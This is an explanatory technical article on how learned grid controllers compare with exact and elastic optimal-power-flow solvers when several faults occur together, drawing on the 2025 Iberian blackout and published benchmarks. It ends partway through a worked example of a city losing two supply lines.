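# Learned controllers and exact solvers in power grids when several faults exceed the model

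## What is being compared, and what is an unmodelled multiple contingency?

A learned controller for a power grid is a trained model, usually a neural network, that receives grid measurements and returns a control action, such as changing generator outputs, switching a line, disconnecting a block of customers or opening a circuit breaker. Human operators, optimisation software and fixed automatic rules currently make these decisions, and all three are prepared for a limited list of faults.

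Researchers propose learned controllers mostly for their speed. Nguyen, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Soft-Constrained AC-OPF in Multiphase Distribution Systems*, trained a network that sets the small generators in a local distribution grid. It ran between 58 and 5,272 times faster than a standard solver, with an average loss in solution quality of about 1% or less. A bolder argument is that a neural network always returns a setting in an emergency, whereas a solver may find none that meets every limit when several components fail together, and so return nothing usable. How good the network's setting is has to be tested, and it depends a lot on the kind of emergency.

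### How a grid stays within its limits

A transmission grid, the high-voltage network between power stations and cities, must operate under three constraints. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) describes them for machine-learning researchers. First, each line can carry only so much current before it overheats and sags towards the ground, where it can arc over; the paper attributes the North American blackout of 2003 to this. Second, voltage must stay within about 10% of its nominal value. Third, generation must match consumption at every moment. Frequency, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America, falls when there is too little generation and rises when there is too much. A deviation of roughly 2 hertz will probably bring down the whole grid.

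Nobody can send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer. Power spreads over all available paths, and if one line drops out, its share moves onto the others (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*). Those lines may then overload and drop out too, starting a cascade. Engineers call the sudden loss of a line, transformer or generator a contingency. A grid with one component out of service is in an N-1 condition, with two out N-2, and with k out N-k. The basic operating rule in Europe and North America is N-1 security, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single component.

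Several layers of equipment and people defend these limits, at very different speeds.

| Typical time after a fault | What acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Protective relays | Detect a fault and order circuit breakers to open |
| Seconds | Generator controls, automatic load shedding, remedial action schemes | Adjust generation and voltage, or take a preset action on a preset condition |
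| Minutes | Operators and dispatch software | Switch lines, rearrange substations, change generator outputs, disconnect customers as a last resort |

Load shedding means deliberately disconnecting customers to save the rest of the grid. A remedial action scheme might, for instance, trip a particular power station whenever a particular line opens.

Acting within minutes is often soon enough for an overheating line, because metal takes time to heat up, but voltage and frequency problems can leave far less time. In the blackout of Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, the grid lost 355 megawatts (MW) of generation around Granada at 12:32:57, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators. It lost another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW at 12:33:17. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the Granada loss, all the alternating-current lines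 from Spain to France and Morocco had disconnected. Spanish operators still had spare shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but they had to switch them in manually and didn't have time.

A dispatch program that answered in a millisecond instead of a minute would probably not have changed the outcome, because the collapse happened faster than people and power stations could carry out its instructions. Comparisons therefore make sense only within a layer of control. A learned dispatch model can be compared with a dispatch solver, a learned load-shedding controller with a fixed shedding scheme, and a learned relay with a conventional one.

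### Optimal power flow and the exact solver

Power flow is the calculation underneath nearly everything else. Given what each generator produces, what customers draw and which lines are in service, it yields the voltage at every node of the network (a "bus") and the flow on every line. Optimal power flow (OPF) searches over the generator settings for the cheapest ones that respect the grid's physical limits:

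$$\min_{u,\,y}\; C(u)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(u,y;d,\tau)=0,\qquad h(u,y;\tau)\le 0.$$

Here $u$ stands for the settings an operator can choose, $y$ for the voltages and flows that follow from them, $d$ for demand, $\tau$ for the network as it currently stands, and $C$ for the cost of generation. The equalities $g$ are the power flow equations. For active power, the part that does useful work, Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, a benchmark of learned OPF methods, write the balance at bus $i$ as

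$$P_{g,i}-P_{d,i}=V_i\sum_j V_j\left(G_{ij}\cos\theta_{ij}+B_{ij}\sin\theta_{ij}\right).$$

The left side is generation minus demand. $V$ is voltage magnitude, $\theta_{ij}$ is the difference in voltage angle between two buses, and $G$ and $B$ describe how well the connection between them conducts. A similar equation covers reactive power, which does no net work but supports the voltage. The inequalities $h$ contain the limits on generator output, voltage and line flow. The feasible region is the set of all settings that satisfy both the equations and the inequalities, and it can be empty after a severe fault.

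AC-OPF uses these full equations. DC-OPF is a linear approximation that fixes all voltage magnitudes and leaves out reactive power. It is much easier to solve, and operators of large networks typically use it, but it cannot represent a voltage problem like the Iberian one.

Security-constrained OPF adds another copy of the constraints for each contingency $k$ on a list $K$:

$$g_k(u,y_k)=0,\qquad h_k(u,y_k)\le 0\qquad\text{for every } k\in K.$$

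One choice of $u$ must now work before any fault and after each listed one. *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which only the automatic generator controls respond after a fault. They raise output when frequency falls and supply reactive power when voltage drops, until each generator reaches its limit. The problem can have several million variables and constraints, and operators need a new solution every few minutes.

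Here, an exact solver returns a solution that meets every stated constraint to a small numerical tolerance, or else reports failure. The solution may not have the lowest possible cost. AC-OPF can have several local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves, though a better one may exist elsewhere. Common algorithms generally certify only that they have found a local optimum, as *An Iterative Approach to Finding Global Solutions of AC Optimal Power Flow* (2021) notes. *The Impacts of Convex Piecewise Linear Cost Formulations on AC Optimal Power* (2020) reports that solvers that prove global optimality can handle a few hundred buses, while real grids have thousands, and that interior-point solvers such as IPOPT quickly find high-quality solutions at realistic scale.

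If a local solver fails to find a feasible setting during an emergency, one may still exist, because the solver may have started its search from a bad point. Deciding whether an AC feasible region is empty is strongly NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

### How a learned policy gets its answers

A learned policy replaces the optimisation with a function $u=\pi_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the vector of measurements and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The heavy computation is done in training, before the policy is used. Three training methods are common, and many projects combine them.

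In imitation learning, a conventional solver first works through thousands of cases, and training then adjusts the network to reproduce the solver's answers $u_i^*$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \left\lVert \pi_\theta(s_i)-u_i^*\right\rVert^2.$$

This formula does not include the constraints. A prediction can be very close to the solver's answer and still overload a line, because optimal answers tend to lie at the edge of the feasible region. *Neural Network Optimal Power Flow via Energy Gradient Flow and Unified Dynamics* (2025) adds that such networks learn patterns only within their training data and are not robust to unseen loads or grid layouts.

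Penalty-based training needs no solved examples. The training loss, in the form that *Homotopy-Guided Self-Supervised Learning of Parametric Solutions for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) uses, is the cost plus a charge for every broken constraint:

$$\min_\theta\; C+\sum_i w_i\,p_i(g_i)+\sum_j w_j\,p_j(h_j).$$

Each $p$ grows with the size of the violation, and each weight $w$ sets how heavily that violation is penalised. Nguyen and colleagues trained their neural network this way, with a power flow calculation in the training loop so that its outputs obey the power flow equations. Training can still favour breaking an operating limit if doing so saves more money than the weighted penalty adds.

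Reinforcement learning suits problems in which one decision affects the next. A program acts on a simulated grid, receives a numerical reward after each step, and gradually changes its policy so as to raise the expected total

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the factor $\gamma$, at most 1, can discount later rewards. Much of this work uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French transmission operator RTE that advances in five-minute steps. The objective is an average, and that matters for rare faults. A policy that blacks out the grid in one scenario out of ten thousand can still score extremely well. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) makes the same point in general terms: standard reinforcement learning gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions,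 especially under rare disturbances.

A situation is out-of-distribution for a learned policy when it is unlike the policy's training data. A small error in a demand forecast moves the inputs slightly away from familiar values. An outage can be worse, because it can change the right answer without changing the inputs. Most of the models that Liu and colleagues benchmark take only customer demand as input, so they return the same dispatch whether or not a line is down. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this problem by including switch positions among the inputs, but their model must still extrapolate when a combination of open switches is unlike any in training.

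To build training data for each test grid, Liu and colleagues attempted 50,000 demand scenarios and kept only those for which the solver converged to a feasible solution. This is sensible for a benchmark of normal dispatch, but it leaves the training data with no examples of what to do when the feasible region is empty, which is when a learned controller is supposed to be useful. The network will still output numbers in that situation, with no indication that they are guesses.

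### Why combinations of faults go unmodelled

An unmodelled contingency is a fault, or a combination of faults, that the controller's design, constraints or training data did not include. Whether a contingency is unmodelled therefore depends on the controller. Two simultaneous line outages may be missing from a neural network's training data but pose no difficulty for a solver that receives the updated grid model, so a fair test requires stating what each controller was given in advance.

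The most obvious reason for leaving out combinations of outages is that there are so many. A grid with $n$ components has $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to lose exactly $k$ of them. *Adversarially Robust Learning for Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow* (Donti, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) uses a realistic model with 4,622 nodes and 6,133 possible single outages, which gives about 18.8 million pairs and about 38 billion triples. One millisecond per check would be optimistic, since the simplest AC methods in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues needed about 18 milliseconds on a grid of only 300 buses. Even at that speed, one processor would need six seconds for the single outages, a little over five hours for the pairs and more than fourteen months for the triples, while the dispatch has to be ready in minutes.

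*Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (Christianson, Cui and colleagues, 2024) describes how operators therefore check single outages and a small number of combinations picked by rules of thumb. This works well most of the time, because few combinations are likely to occur or cause trouble, but it offers no assurance about the combinations they leave out. Donti and colleagues use gradient methods to search for the most damaging combination instead of listing them all. In 21 minutes on a laptop, they obtained a dispatch with three to four times fewer violations under triple outages than an ordinary OPF, though their search cannot guarantee that it has found the worst case.

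If outages were independent, leaving most combinations of them out of the model would do little harm. In an invented example, two lines that are each out of service at random for 10 hours a year would be out together for about 41 seconds a year. If both lines were on the same towers, and a storm brought the towers down for two days once in twenty years, that alone would average 2.4 hours a year, about 200 times as much. Shared causes also make joint outages much more common in real grids. They include wildfires, ice storms and the loss of a gas pipeline that feeds several power stations.

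Hidden defects in protection create another kind of dependence. A relay with a wrong setting can cause no trouble for years, until a nearby fault pushes current or voltage into the range where the setting matters. The relay then disconnects a healthy component or fails to isolate a faulty one. Because the first outage causes the second, multiplying their separate probabilities would give far too low an estimate of the chance that both occur.

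Regulators partly recognise such combinations. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017) calls several simultaneous contingencies with a common cause an "exceptional contingency". It defines a grid's normal state as one in which the grid is within its limits and would remain so after any contingency on a contingency list, once available remedial actions are taken into account. A grid described as "secure" is therefore secure only against the contingencies on a particular list.

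*Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements*, a standard from North America's reliability organisation, NERC, distinguishes planning events from extreme events. The planning events include several multiple faults, such as a fault with a stuck circuit breaker, a fault with a failed protection component that has no backup, and the loss of two adjacent circuits on the same towers. If a study shows that the grid could not withstand one of these, the planner must draw up a corrective plan. For extreme events, such as the loss of every line in a shared corridor or a successful cyber attack, planners study the cases they expect to be most severe. If they find cascading, they must evaluate ways to reduce its likelihood or consequences, but they need not draw up a corrective plan.

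An event's classification can depend on timing. Losing two lines counts as a planning event if the grid is adjusted between the losses, but as an extreme event if there is no time to adjust it.

### Four situations that look alike

Solvers fail in situations that have little in common, so a failure does not by itself show that a learned controller would help. A small invented grid illustrates the differences. A city draws its power from a distant, strong source over three identical parallel lines, each with a thermal rating of 60 MW.

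There is also an electrical ceiling. If the source holds voltage $E$, the lines have a combined reactance $X$ (roughly, their resistance to alternating current) and the city draws a fixed active power $P$, then the voltage $V$ at the city must satisfy

$$V^4-E^2V^2+P^2X^2=0,$$

which has a real solution only if $P\le E^2/(2X)$. Say this ceiling is 100 MW for a single line. It rises in proportion to the number of lines in service. With demand anywhere up to 120 MW the grid is N-1 secure, since any two lines can carry the load. Now two lines fail at once, and nobody had planned for that.

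**Unlisted but feasible.** At a demand of 50 MW, the remaining line can carry the full load, so every limit still holds even though the double outage was not on the list. In a larger grid, operators might first have to change some generator outputs, and a solver given the new network can calculate which ones. A learned policy that also finds a good answer here generalises, but it could only be better than the solver by being faster.

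At 90 MW, the line is 30 MW over its rating, and the problem is feasible only with load shedding. An OPF that treats demand as fixed has no feasible solution and reports failure because it is required to serve all 90 MW. A solver that may cut load at a stated penalty can solve the problem by disconnecting 30 MW. People who say that solvers break down usually seem to have the fixed-demand case in mind.

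**No steady state.** At 110 MW, demand exceeds the maximum power the remaining line can deliver, and the equation above has no real solution. The voltage collapses instead of settling at a low value that an operator could then correct. Cutting a little over 10 MW quickly enough would restore an equilibrium, and cutting 50 MW would bring the line back within its rating, so whether an event belongs here or in the previous case depends partly on how quickly load is cut. In other events an equilibrium exists mathematically, but the swings after the fault carry the grid away from it. OPF describes only steady states, so it is unsuitable for the first seconds after a fault, as is a learned policy trained in a simulator that models only steady states.

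**A wrong model.** Suppose the city's demand is again 50 MW, but the relay on the last line trips at 45 MW because of an old setting error. Each line carries about 17 MW when three are in service and 25 MW when two are, so neither normal operation nor any single outage reveals the error. After the double outage, the solver returns a dispatch that satisfies every constraint in its model, but the last line must now carry all 50 MW, so its relay trips and the city loses power.

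The Iberian blackout fits much of this last description. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the operators' calculations showed the system was N-1 secure through that morning. ENTSO-E's panel found that many protection settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the system's needs, and that some conventional generators did not meet the rules for voltage support. Automatic load shedding operated but could not stop a collapse caused by excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage further.

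A policy trained on simulations from the same faulty model inherits its errors. A policy that reads live voltages might react when they differ from the model's predictions, but there is little reason to expect this unless its training simulations included generators that disconnect when the rules require them to stay connected.

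## What does an exact solver do when no feasible solution exists?

When no setting satisfies every limit, a strict solver stops with an error, and the power stations keep following the last instruction they received. Some grid operators already use remedies for this every day.

### From the fault to the error message

Suppose several lines trip at once and the control room's software receives the new network. The simplest thing it can run is a power flow, usually by Newton's method. The method starts from a guess at all the voltages, often the values from before the fault, and calculates how far power is from balancing at each bus. It then solves a linear approximation of the equations for a correction:

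$$J(x_k)\,\Delta x=-F(x_k),\qquad x_{k+1}=x_k+\Delta x.$$

Here $x_k$ is the current guess, $F$ is the list of imbalances, and the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of rates at which those imbalances change with the voltages. When the guess is close to a solution, a few rounds are enough. If no solution exists, the imbalances can't all reach zero, and the guesses keep shifting or grow out of control until the program stops. Ma, Sen Biswas and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Period Sparse Optimization for Proactive Grid Blackout Diagnosis* that industry-standard simulators still diverge in this way on a collapsed grid and return little information. The user doesn't learn where the shortage is or how much load to cut.

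An OPF solver can also adjust the generators, but it does little better on an infeasible problem. An interior-point solver such as IPOPT may stop at a point where no small change reduces the violations, or run until it reaches its iteration limit. A mixed-integer solver, which also makes on/off choices such as which generators run, may run out of time before it has searched enough combinations.

Gambella, Marecek and Mevissen (2019), in *Projections onto the Set of Feasible Inputs*, write that all available solvers have difficulty detecting infeasibility reliably, and that most only report it and leave a person to deal with it. They made small test grids infeasible by tightening the limits, then tried Couenne, a global solver that can in principle prove that no solution exists. Couenne did not prove infeasibility within 120 seconds on any of the grids, although the largest had only 118 buses.

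Generators still need output targets when the solver finds no solution. In most of Texas, a dispatch program run by the grid operator ERCOT sends these targets, known as base points. *Emergency Basepoints Calculation and Deployment* (2006), an ERCOT design paper, specifies that frequency control keeps using the last base points if that program fails. Under the current procedure in ERCOT (2026), emergency base points activate automatically after 425 seconds without an updated dispatch solution. ERCOT (2025) also requires the operator on duty to check that the program has solved and that its answer is reasonable.

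These rules cover any failure of the program, so we cannot tell from them how often infeasibility is the cause. Running on old instructions for seven minutes probably does no harm when the grid is calm, but after a multiple outage those instructions may no longer suit the grid.

### Divergence does not prove infeasibility

Newton's method can also fail when a feasible solution exists. Kim and Wright (2018), in *An Sℓ1LP-Active Set Approach for Feasibility Restoration in Power Systems*, removed lines one at a time from several test grids and collected the cases in which Newton's method failed although the network was still connected. One was the loss of line 1458 in a 2,746-bus model of the Polish grid. Their algorithm found a setting for this case that stayed within the voltage limits and shed no load. Newton's method had failed because the Jacobian became singular, so the linear system no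 longer determined a unique correction.

Jereminov, Bromberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Feasibility within Power Flow*, found the same problem at a much larger scale. They ran a commercial simulator on a synthetic model of the entire US grid with about 80,000 buses. At 80% of the base loading, the simulator diverged and indicated a blackout, although their own solver found a feasible solution. At 110%, it diverged again and no solution existed, but the user would have seen the same failure as at 80%.

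Multiple outages make such false alarms more likely because the voltages from before the fault become a poor starting guess. Kim and Wright still consider failure from a reasonable starting point strong evidence that no solution exists, but they know of no Newton-based method that can reliably determine whether one exists.

Convergence can also be misleading, because it shows only that the power flow equations balance. When Kim and Wright raised the impedance of every line in a 57-bus grid by 80%, a standard Newton solver still converged within ten iterations, but the voltages at some buses were too low for practical operation. Bringing them back within limits required shedding 27 MW across ten buses.

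### Letting the solver break its limits

An elastic formulation allows the solver to miss its constraints at a stated penalty. In the notation used earlier for OPF, a general version is

$$\min_{u,y,r,s}\; C(u)+\sum_i v_i|r_i|+\sum_j w_j s_j\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(u,y)=r,\quad h(u,y)\le s,\quad s\ge 0.$$

The slack variable $s_j$ is the amount by which limit $j$ is broken, and $r_i$ is the power missing or left over at bus $i$. A generator's upper limit, for example, becomes $P_g-s^+\le P^{\max}$. In this general form an answer always exists, because any settings satisfy the constraints if the slacks are large enough.

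The weights $v$ and $w$ determine whether the solver cuts load or overloads a line. The invented city from earlier has a demand of 90 MW and one remaining line rated at 60 MW. If the penalty per megawatt is higher for cutting load than for overloading the line, the solver overloads the line by 30 MW; if it is lower, the solver cuts 30 MW of load.

The solution also depends on the form of the penalty. Kim and Wright use one proportional to the size of the violation, $\omega\lVert c(x)\rVert_1$, where $c(x)$ collects the mismatches in the equations. If $\omega$ is large enough, then under reasonable conditions a local solution of the penalised problem also solves the strict one, so allowing violations does no harm when a feasible solution exists. A squared penalty generally leaves small violations behind, because they add almost nothing to the penalty. In most of the tests by Gambella and colleagues,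 penalising the sum of the slacks placed the violations on the limits that they had tightened. Penalising only the largest slack spread the violation over every limit, regardless of which ones had been tightened.

### Locating the shortage

The simplest elastic model for diagnosis leaves the loads and generators alone and adds an imaginary current source at every bus. Jereminov and colleagues call these infeasibility currents, and solve

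$$\min_{V,\,I_F}\;\tfrac12\lVert I_F\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad YV+I_{NL}(V)=I_F,$$

where $Y$ describes the lines and other linear equipment, $I_{NL}$ the currents of the loads and generators, and $I_F$ the imaginary sources. If every imaginary current comes out at zero, the original power flow has a solution. If some do not, their sizes show how much is missing and where. If the program diverges, the fault lies with the algorithm, because the enlarged problem always has a solution.

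In the middle case, the solver may stop at a local minimum with nonzero currents even though a zero-current solution exists, because the problem is nonconvex. Zero currents also don't show whether a line exceeds its thermal rating, since the formulation doesn't include those ratings.

Still, the method can be very useful. Jereminov and colleagues applied it to a model of a real grid with over 5,000 buses after the model had collapsed under a contingency, and the results pointed to a local shortage of reactive power. Switching on a nearby device that supplies reactive power made the case feasible without cutting load. They also removed one branch at a nuclear station in the synthetic US grid, which made that case infeasible. Replacing a fixed capacitor with an adjustable one made it feasible again, also without cutting load.

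Minimising the sum of squares tends to smear the shortage over the whole network, because many small currents cost less than one large one. Li, Pandey and colleagues (2019), in *A LASSO-Inspired Approach for Localizing Power System Infeasibility*, therefore add a second charge with its own weight $c_i$ at each bus:

$$\min_{V,\,I_F}\;\tfrac12\lVert I_F\rVert_2^2+\sum_i c_i\left(|I^R_{F,i}|+|I^I_{F,i}|\right).$$

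The constraint is the same as before, and $R$ and $I$ mark the real and imaginary parts of each current. The algorithm starts from the solution that spreads current across many buses, gives a low $c_i$ to the buses with the largest currents and a high one to the rest, and solves again. It repeats this, giving the low $c_i$ to fewer and fewer buses.

On a 14-bus grid loaded to 4.5 times its normal level, the sum-of-squares method placed currents at 13 buses. An ordinary sparse penalty, with one weight for the whole grid, placed them at five, and a version with a separate weight for each bus placed them at one. This last version also traced the collapse to a single bus in a model of the eastern US grid with over 80,000 buses and 7% extra load. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the buses with the largest initial currents are not always the real source of the problem, so the result is a good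 starting point but may not be the smallest possible repair.

More recently, Ma and colleagues looked for weak points that persist as stress on the grid rises. Their method takes about 200 seconds per scenario on grids of more than 2,000 buses, which is fast enough for planning but slow for an emergency.

### Why flexible demand is sometimes not enough

An operator cannot inject an imaginary current. To turn the diagnosis into an instruction, the slack has to correspond to something people can do, such as disconnecting customers. Kim and Wright let the solver cut a fraction $\rho_i$ of the demand at each load bus and adjust generator $i$ up or down by fractions $\sigma_i^+$ and $\sigma_i^-$, and minimise

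$$\sum_{i\in\text{generators}}|P_i|(\sigma_i^++\sigma_i^-)+\sum_{i\in\text{loads}}(|P_i|+|Q_i|)\,\rho_i,$$

where $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are active and reactive power. The power flow equations and voltage limits stay in force.

This recovered 13 of the 16 single-line outages where Newton's method had failed on a 300-bus grid. On a Polish model with 2,383 buses, it recovered both such cases, each time by cutting about 184 MW across 17 or 18 buses. On the 2,746-bus Polish model, it solved 160 of 290 cases (the paper also gives the total as 268 in one place), and a second solver confirmed that the other 130 were infeasible. Each Polish solution that the paper lists in detail took less than half a second on a laptop.

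Nearly half of the hard cases on one grid had no solution even with load shedding allowed. *Relaxations of AC Maximal Load Delivery for Severe Contingency Analysis* (Coffrin, Bent and colleagues, 2017) uses a five-bus example to show how load shedding can fail to make a case solvable.

Suppose the outages leave bus 3 isolated with a generator that can produce between 10 and 100 MW. The bus has no load, so the output has to be zero, but the model's lower limit is 10 MW. Cutting load elsewhere won't restore feasibility. The generator has to shut down, and the model needs an on/off variable to allow that.

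Other outages isolate bus 2, which has no load or generator but does have a fixed shunt, a device permanently connected between the bus and earth. It exchanges power in proportion to the square of the voltage. With nothing else at the bus, the balance requires

$$Y^s|V_2|^2=0,\qquad 0.9\le|V_2|\le1.1,$$

where $Y^s$ is the shunt's admittance, which isn't zero. Both conditions cannot hold, so the solver must be able to disconnect the shunt.

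A stranded line causes a similar problem. Even an unloaded line behaves a little like a capacitor, and if buses 4 and 5 are left with only the line between them, no voltages within the normal range satisfy the line's equations. In a real grid the voltages would drop to zero on their own, but the solver can set them to zero only if the model includes an option to treat the buses as dead.

### How many severe cases can be recovered?

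Coffrin and colleagues built these options into a problem they call maximal load delivery, which asks how much demand a badly damaged grid can still serve. With on/off variables $z^v$ for buses and $z^g$ for generators, and fractions $z^s$ and $z^d$ for the shunts and loads that remain connected, the solver maximises

$$\sum_i M^v z_i^v+\sum_i M^g z_i^g+\sum_i M^s z_i^s+\sum_i\omega_i|P_i^d|\,z_i^d,$$

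subject to the AC power flow equations and the usual operating limits. The last term is the demand served, $P_i^d$, weighted by priority $\omega_i$. The large weights $M$ steer the solver towards cutting load before it starts removing equipment.

The tests covered seven grids, with 1,000 random scenarios per grid. Each scenario removed 30% of the lines and transformers. The table shows the share of scenarios solved, with the average time for the solved ones in brackets.

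| Grid | Branches removed | Full AC model | On/off choices made continuous | Convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 buses | 36 | 98.6% (16 s) | 94.4% (0.1 s) | 100% (0.1 s) |
| 240 buses | 134 | 71.3% (18 s) | 98.7% (1.5 s) | 100% (0.3 s) |
| 1,354 buses | 597 | 94.1% (221 s) | 100% (5.5 s) | 100% (2.3 s) |
| 1,888 buses | 759 | 84.3% (99 s) | 88.4% (11 s) | 100% (2.5 s) |
| Polish, 2,383 buses | 869 | 86.0% (122 s) | 100% (7.6 s) | 100% (3.0 s) |
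| Polish, 3,120 buses | 1,108 | 15.7% (660 s) | 99.9% (9.5 s) | 100% (4.0 s) |
| 6,468 buses | 2,700 | 14.5% (865 s) | 35.6% (57 s) | 100% (12 s) |

The full model succeeded in 66% of the 7,000 scenarios, even with a time limit of 25 minutes per case. Making the on/off choices continuous raised this to 88%, but allowed answers in which a bus might be 40% in service. The convex relaxation solved every case. It replaces products of voltages with new variables $W$ and requires only $|W_{ij}|^2\le W_{ii}W_{jj}$, instead of the equality that holds physically. The relaxed problem is far easier to solve, but its optimal value is an upper bound on the objective, and its solution may not correspond to any setting the grid can reach.

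Coffrin and colleagues found the bound to be within 0.02% of the full model on average, but they could calculate this gap only where all four of their formulations converged, which was 54 of the 1,000 scenarios on the largest grid. The gap also refers to the whole objective, in which keeping one bus in service counts a hundred times as much as serving the largest single load. A gap of 0.02% in that total could therefore be a gap of 2% or more in the load served.

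The results also cover only the largest connected piece of each broken grid, leaving out the smaller islands. Solvers and computers have improved since, but finding a good AC setting for a large, badly damaged grid is hard even when the formulation guarantees that one exists. This is probably where a learned policy could help most, although its answers would have to satisfy the same AC equations.

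### Penalty prices in working dispatch software

Elastic formulations are already routine in Australia. The market operator, AEMO, uses a linear program with violation variables as its dispatch engine for the eastern and southern states, according to its *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024). Each type of constraint has its own penalty factor. These factors set the order of priority when constraints conflict, according to AEMO's *Policy and process documentation*, so the engine violates the constraints with the lowest penalty factors first.

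Western Australia has a separate engine that works on the same principle. If it finds no feasible solution, it uses the penalties to determine which constraints to relax and by how much. AEMO must publish the number and type of relaxed constraints every quarter.

Violations happen in practice. The engine broke a network constraint in the 09:55 dispatch interval documented by the market news site WattClarity in *Violation of the ‘N>MPWW_94T_71’ constraint equation, on Friday 19th December 2025* (2025). People also have to maintain the penalties. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* lists a penalty adjustment in Western Australia that took effect on 4 December 2025.

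Relaxing a limit in the solver doesn't change what the equipment can withstand. Equipment can often exceed a thermal limit for a few minutes, and a penalty in the solver is a sensible way to represent that. Relay thresholds allow no such leeway. If the solver accepts a penalty for exceeding one, the relay will trip the line and the dispatch will be wrong.

### Planning for more faults in advance

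The other remedy, called robust or N-k security-constrained OPF, is to enlarge the list of faults that the dispatch must survive, so that fewer faults fall outside the model. This is difficult because there are many combinations of faults, and because each added fault shrinks the feasible region.

If the invented city had to withstand losing two of its three lines without shedding load after the fault, it could never draw more than 60 MW. At a demand of 90 MW, operators would have to disconnect 30 MW of customers every day to guard against a double outage that might happen once in twenty years. For many severe faults, it is better to accept some load shedding if they happen than to disconnect customers in advance.

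CAN∂Y, the adversarial method of Donti and colleagues, combines a larger fault set with slack variables. It involves no neural network, although it borrows its approach from the training of networks that withstand attacks. The dispatch $x$ plays against an attacker who chooses outages $y$:

$$\min_x\max_{y\in Y}\; f_{\text{base}}(x)+f_{\text{cont}}(z,y)+\tfrac12\lVert s\rVert_2^2,\qquad Y=\Big\{y\in[0,1]^n:\sum_j y_j\le k\Big\}.$$

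The two $f$ terms are generation costs before and after the outages, $z$ is the small adjustments operators can make afterwards, and $s$ is the remaining imbalance at each bus. The value $y_j$ is the fraction of its capacity that component $j$ has lost, so 0.3 means a 30% loss and 1 means the component is out.

These partial outages rarely happen in practice, but they make the problem smooth enough for the algorithm to follow a gradient. It takes up to ten steps towards a more damaging attack, then one step towards a dispatch that withstands it, and repeats. Each step takes about as much computation for three outages as for one, so the method doesn't have to check billions of combinations.

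Donti and colleagues compared their method's dispatch with those from ordinary optimal power flow (OPF) and a standard N-1 security-constrained solver in the PowerModels software, using random samples of outages on their 4,622-node grid.

| Outages | Cases tested | Violations, ordinary OPF | Violations, N-1 solver | Violations, CAN∂Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6,133 | 59 | 37 | 36 |
| Two | 359,712 | 10,572 | 4,005 | 3,580 |
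| Three | 428,730 | 4,086 | 5,391 | 1,122 |

The gain over the N-1 solver is about 11% for double outages and nearly a factor of five for triple outages. The N-1 solver did worse than the ordinary OPF under triple outages, so preparing for single faults doesn't necessarily help when several occur at once. The ordinary OPF also had far fewer violations per case with three outages than with two. This is odd, since losing a third component seldom reduces violations, and it makes comparisons between the rows doubtful.

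The test took several days and covered only about one in 90,000 possible triple outages. A random sample of that size can estimate how often the dispatch fails, but it will probably miss the worst combinations. The ordinary OPF had avoided 191 of the 1,122 violations that remained, so the method also moved some of the risk elsewhere. Probably no dispatch can be fully secure, because three outages can often cut off a part of the grid that cannot supply itself.

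### What a learned policy has to beat

A solver returns nothing on an infeasible case because its limits are hard constraints. An elastic solver, which has slack variables, would also have returned an answer, so beating a hard-constrained solver on these cases is weak evidence for a learned policy. A fair comparison would use an elastic solver with the same information about the grid, permitted actions (including load shedding) and deadline as the learned policy. It should also count the elastic solver's failures, which may be common on large damaged grids.

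Solve times of a few seconds to a few minutes are acceptable for dispatch but too slow for a relay or for a fast emergency such as the Iberian blackout. The elastic models described here, like any OPF, also calculate only a steady state. The maximal load delivery model, for instance, leaves out how quickly generators can change their output, so it cannot show whether the grid would survive the change to the new setting.

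Making the constraints elastic doesn't correct a wrong model of the grid either. In the invented city with the faulty relay setting, the solver would set every slack to zero, and the city would still lose power.

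## What would graceful degradation mean, and how is it measured?

A controller degrades gracefully if its performance falls gradually as faults become more severe. To test for this, we need a measure of performance, a measure of severity, and a limit on how much performance may fall for each step in severity. All three are hard to choose, mainly because relays turn small overloads into total losses.

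### A city that loses two of its three lines

Another invented city has a demand of 100 MW. Three identical lines feed it, each rated at 40 MW, and its own 20 MW generator is idle at first. A relay trips any line that stays above 40 MW for longer than a short delay. The example ignores losses and voltage.

With all three lines in service, each carries about 33 MW. If one fails, the other two carry 50 MW each until the generator starts, which reduces the load on each line to exactly 40 MW. The city therefore keeps its power after any single outage, provided the generator starts before the relays operate.

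If two lines fail together, the city can get at most 40 MW over the remaining line and 20 MW from the generator, so it has to shed at least 40 MW.

| Controller | Action | Flow on the last line | Load served in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict solver | None, because no feasible solution exists | 100 MW | 0 MW |
| Elastic solver | Starts the generator, sheds 40 MW | 40 MW | 60 MW |
| Learned policy, one action | Starts the generator, sheds 25 MW | 55 MW | 0 MW |
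| Learned policy, two actions | Starts the generator, sheds 25 MW twice | 55 MW, then 30 MW | 50 MW |

With one action, the learned policy overloads the line by 15 MW, which is much closer to a workable answer than the strict solver's 60 MW overload. The relay trips in both cases, and the generator then fails too because it cannot carry the remaining 75 MW alone.

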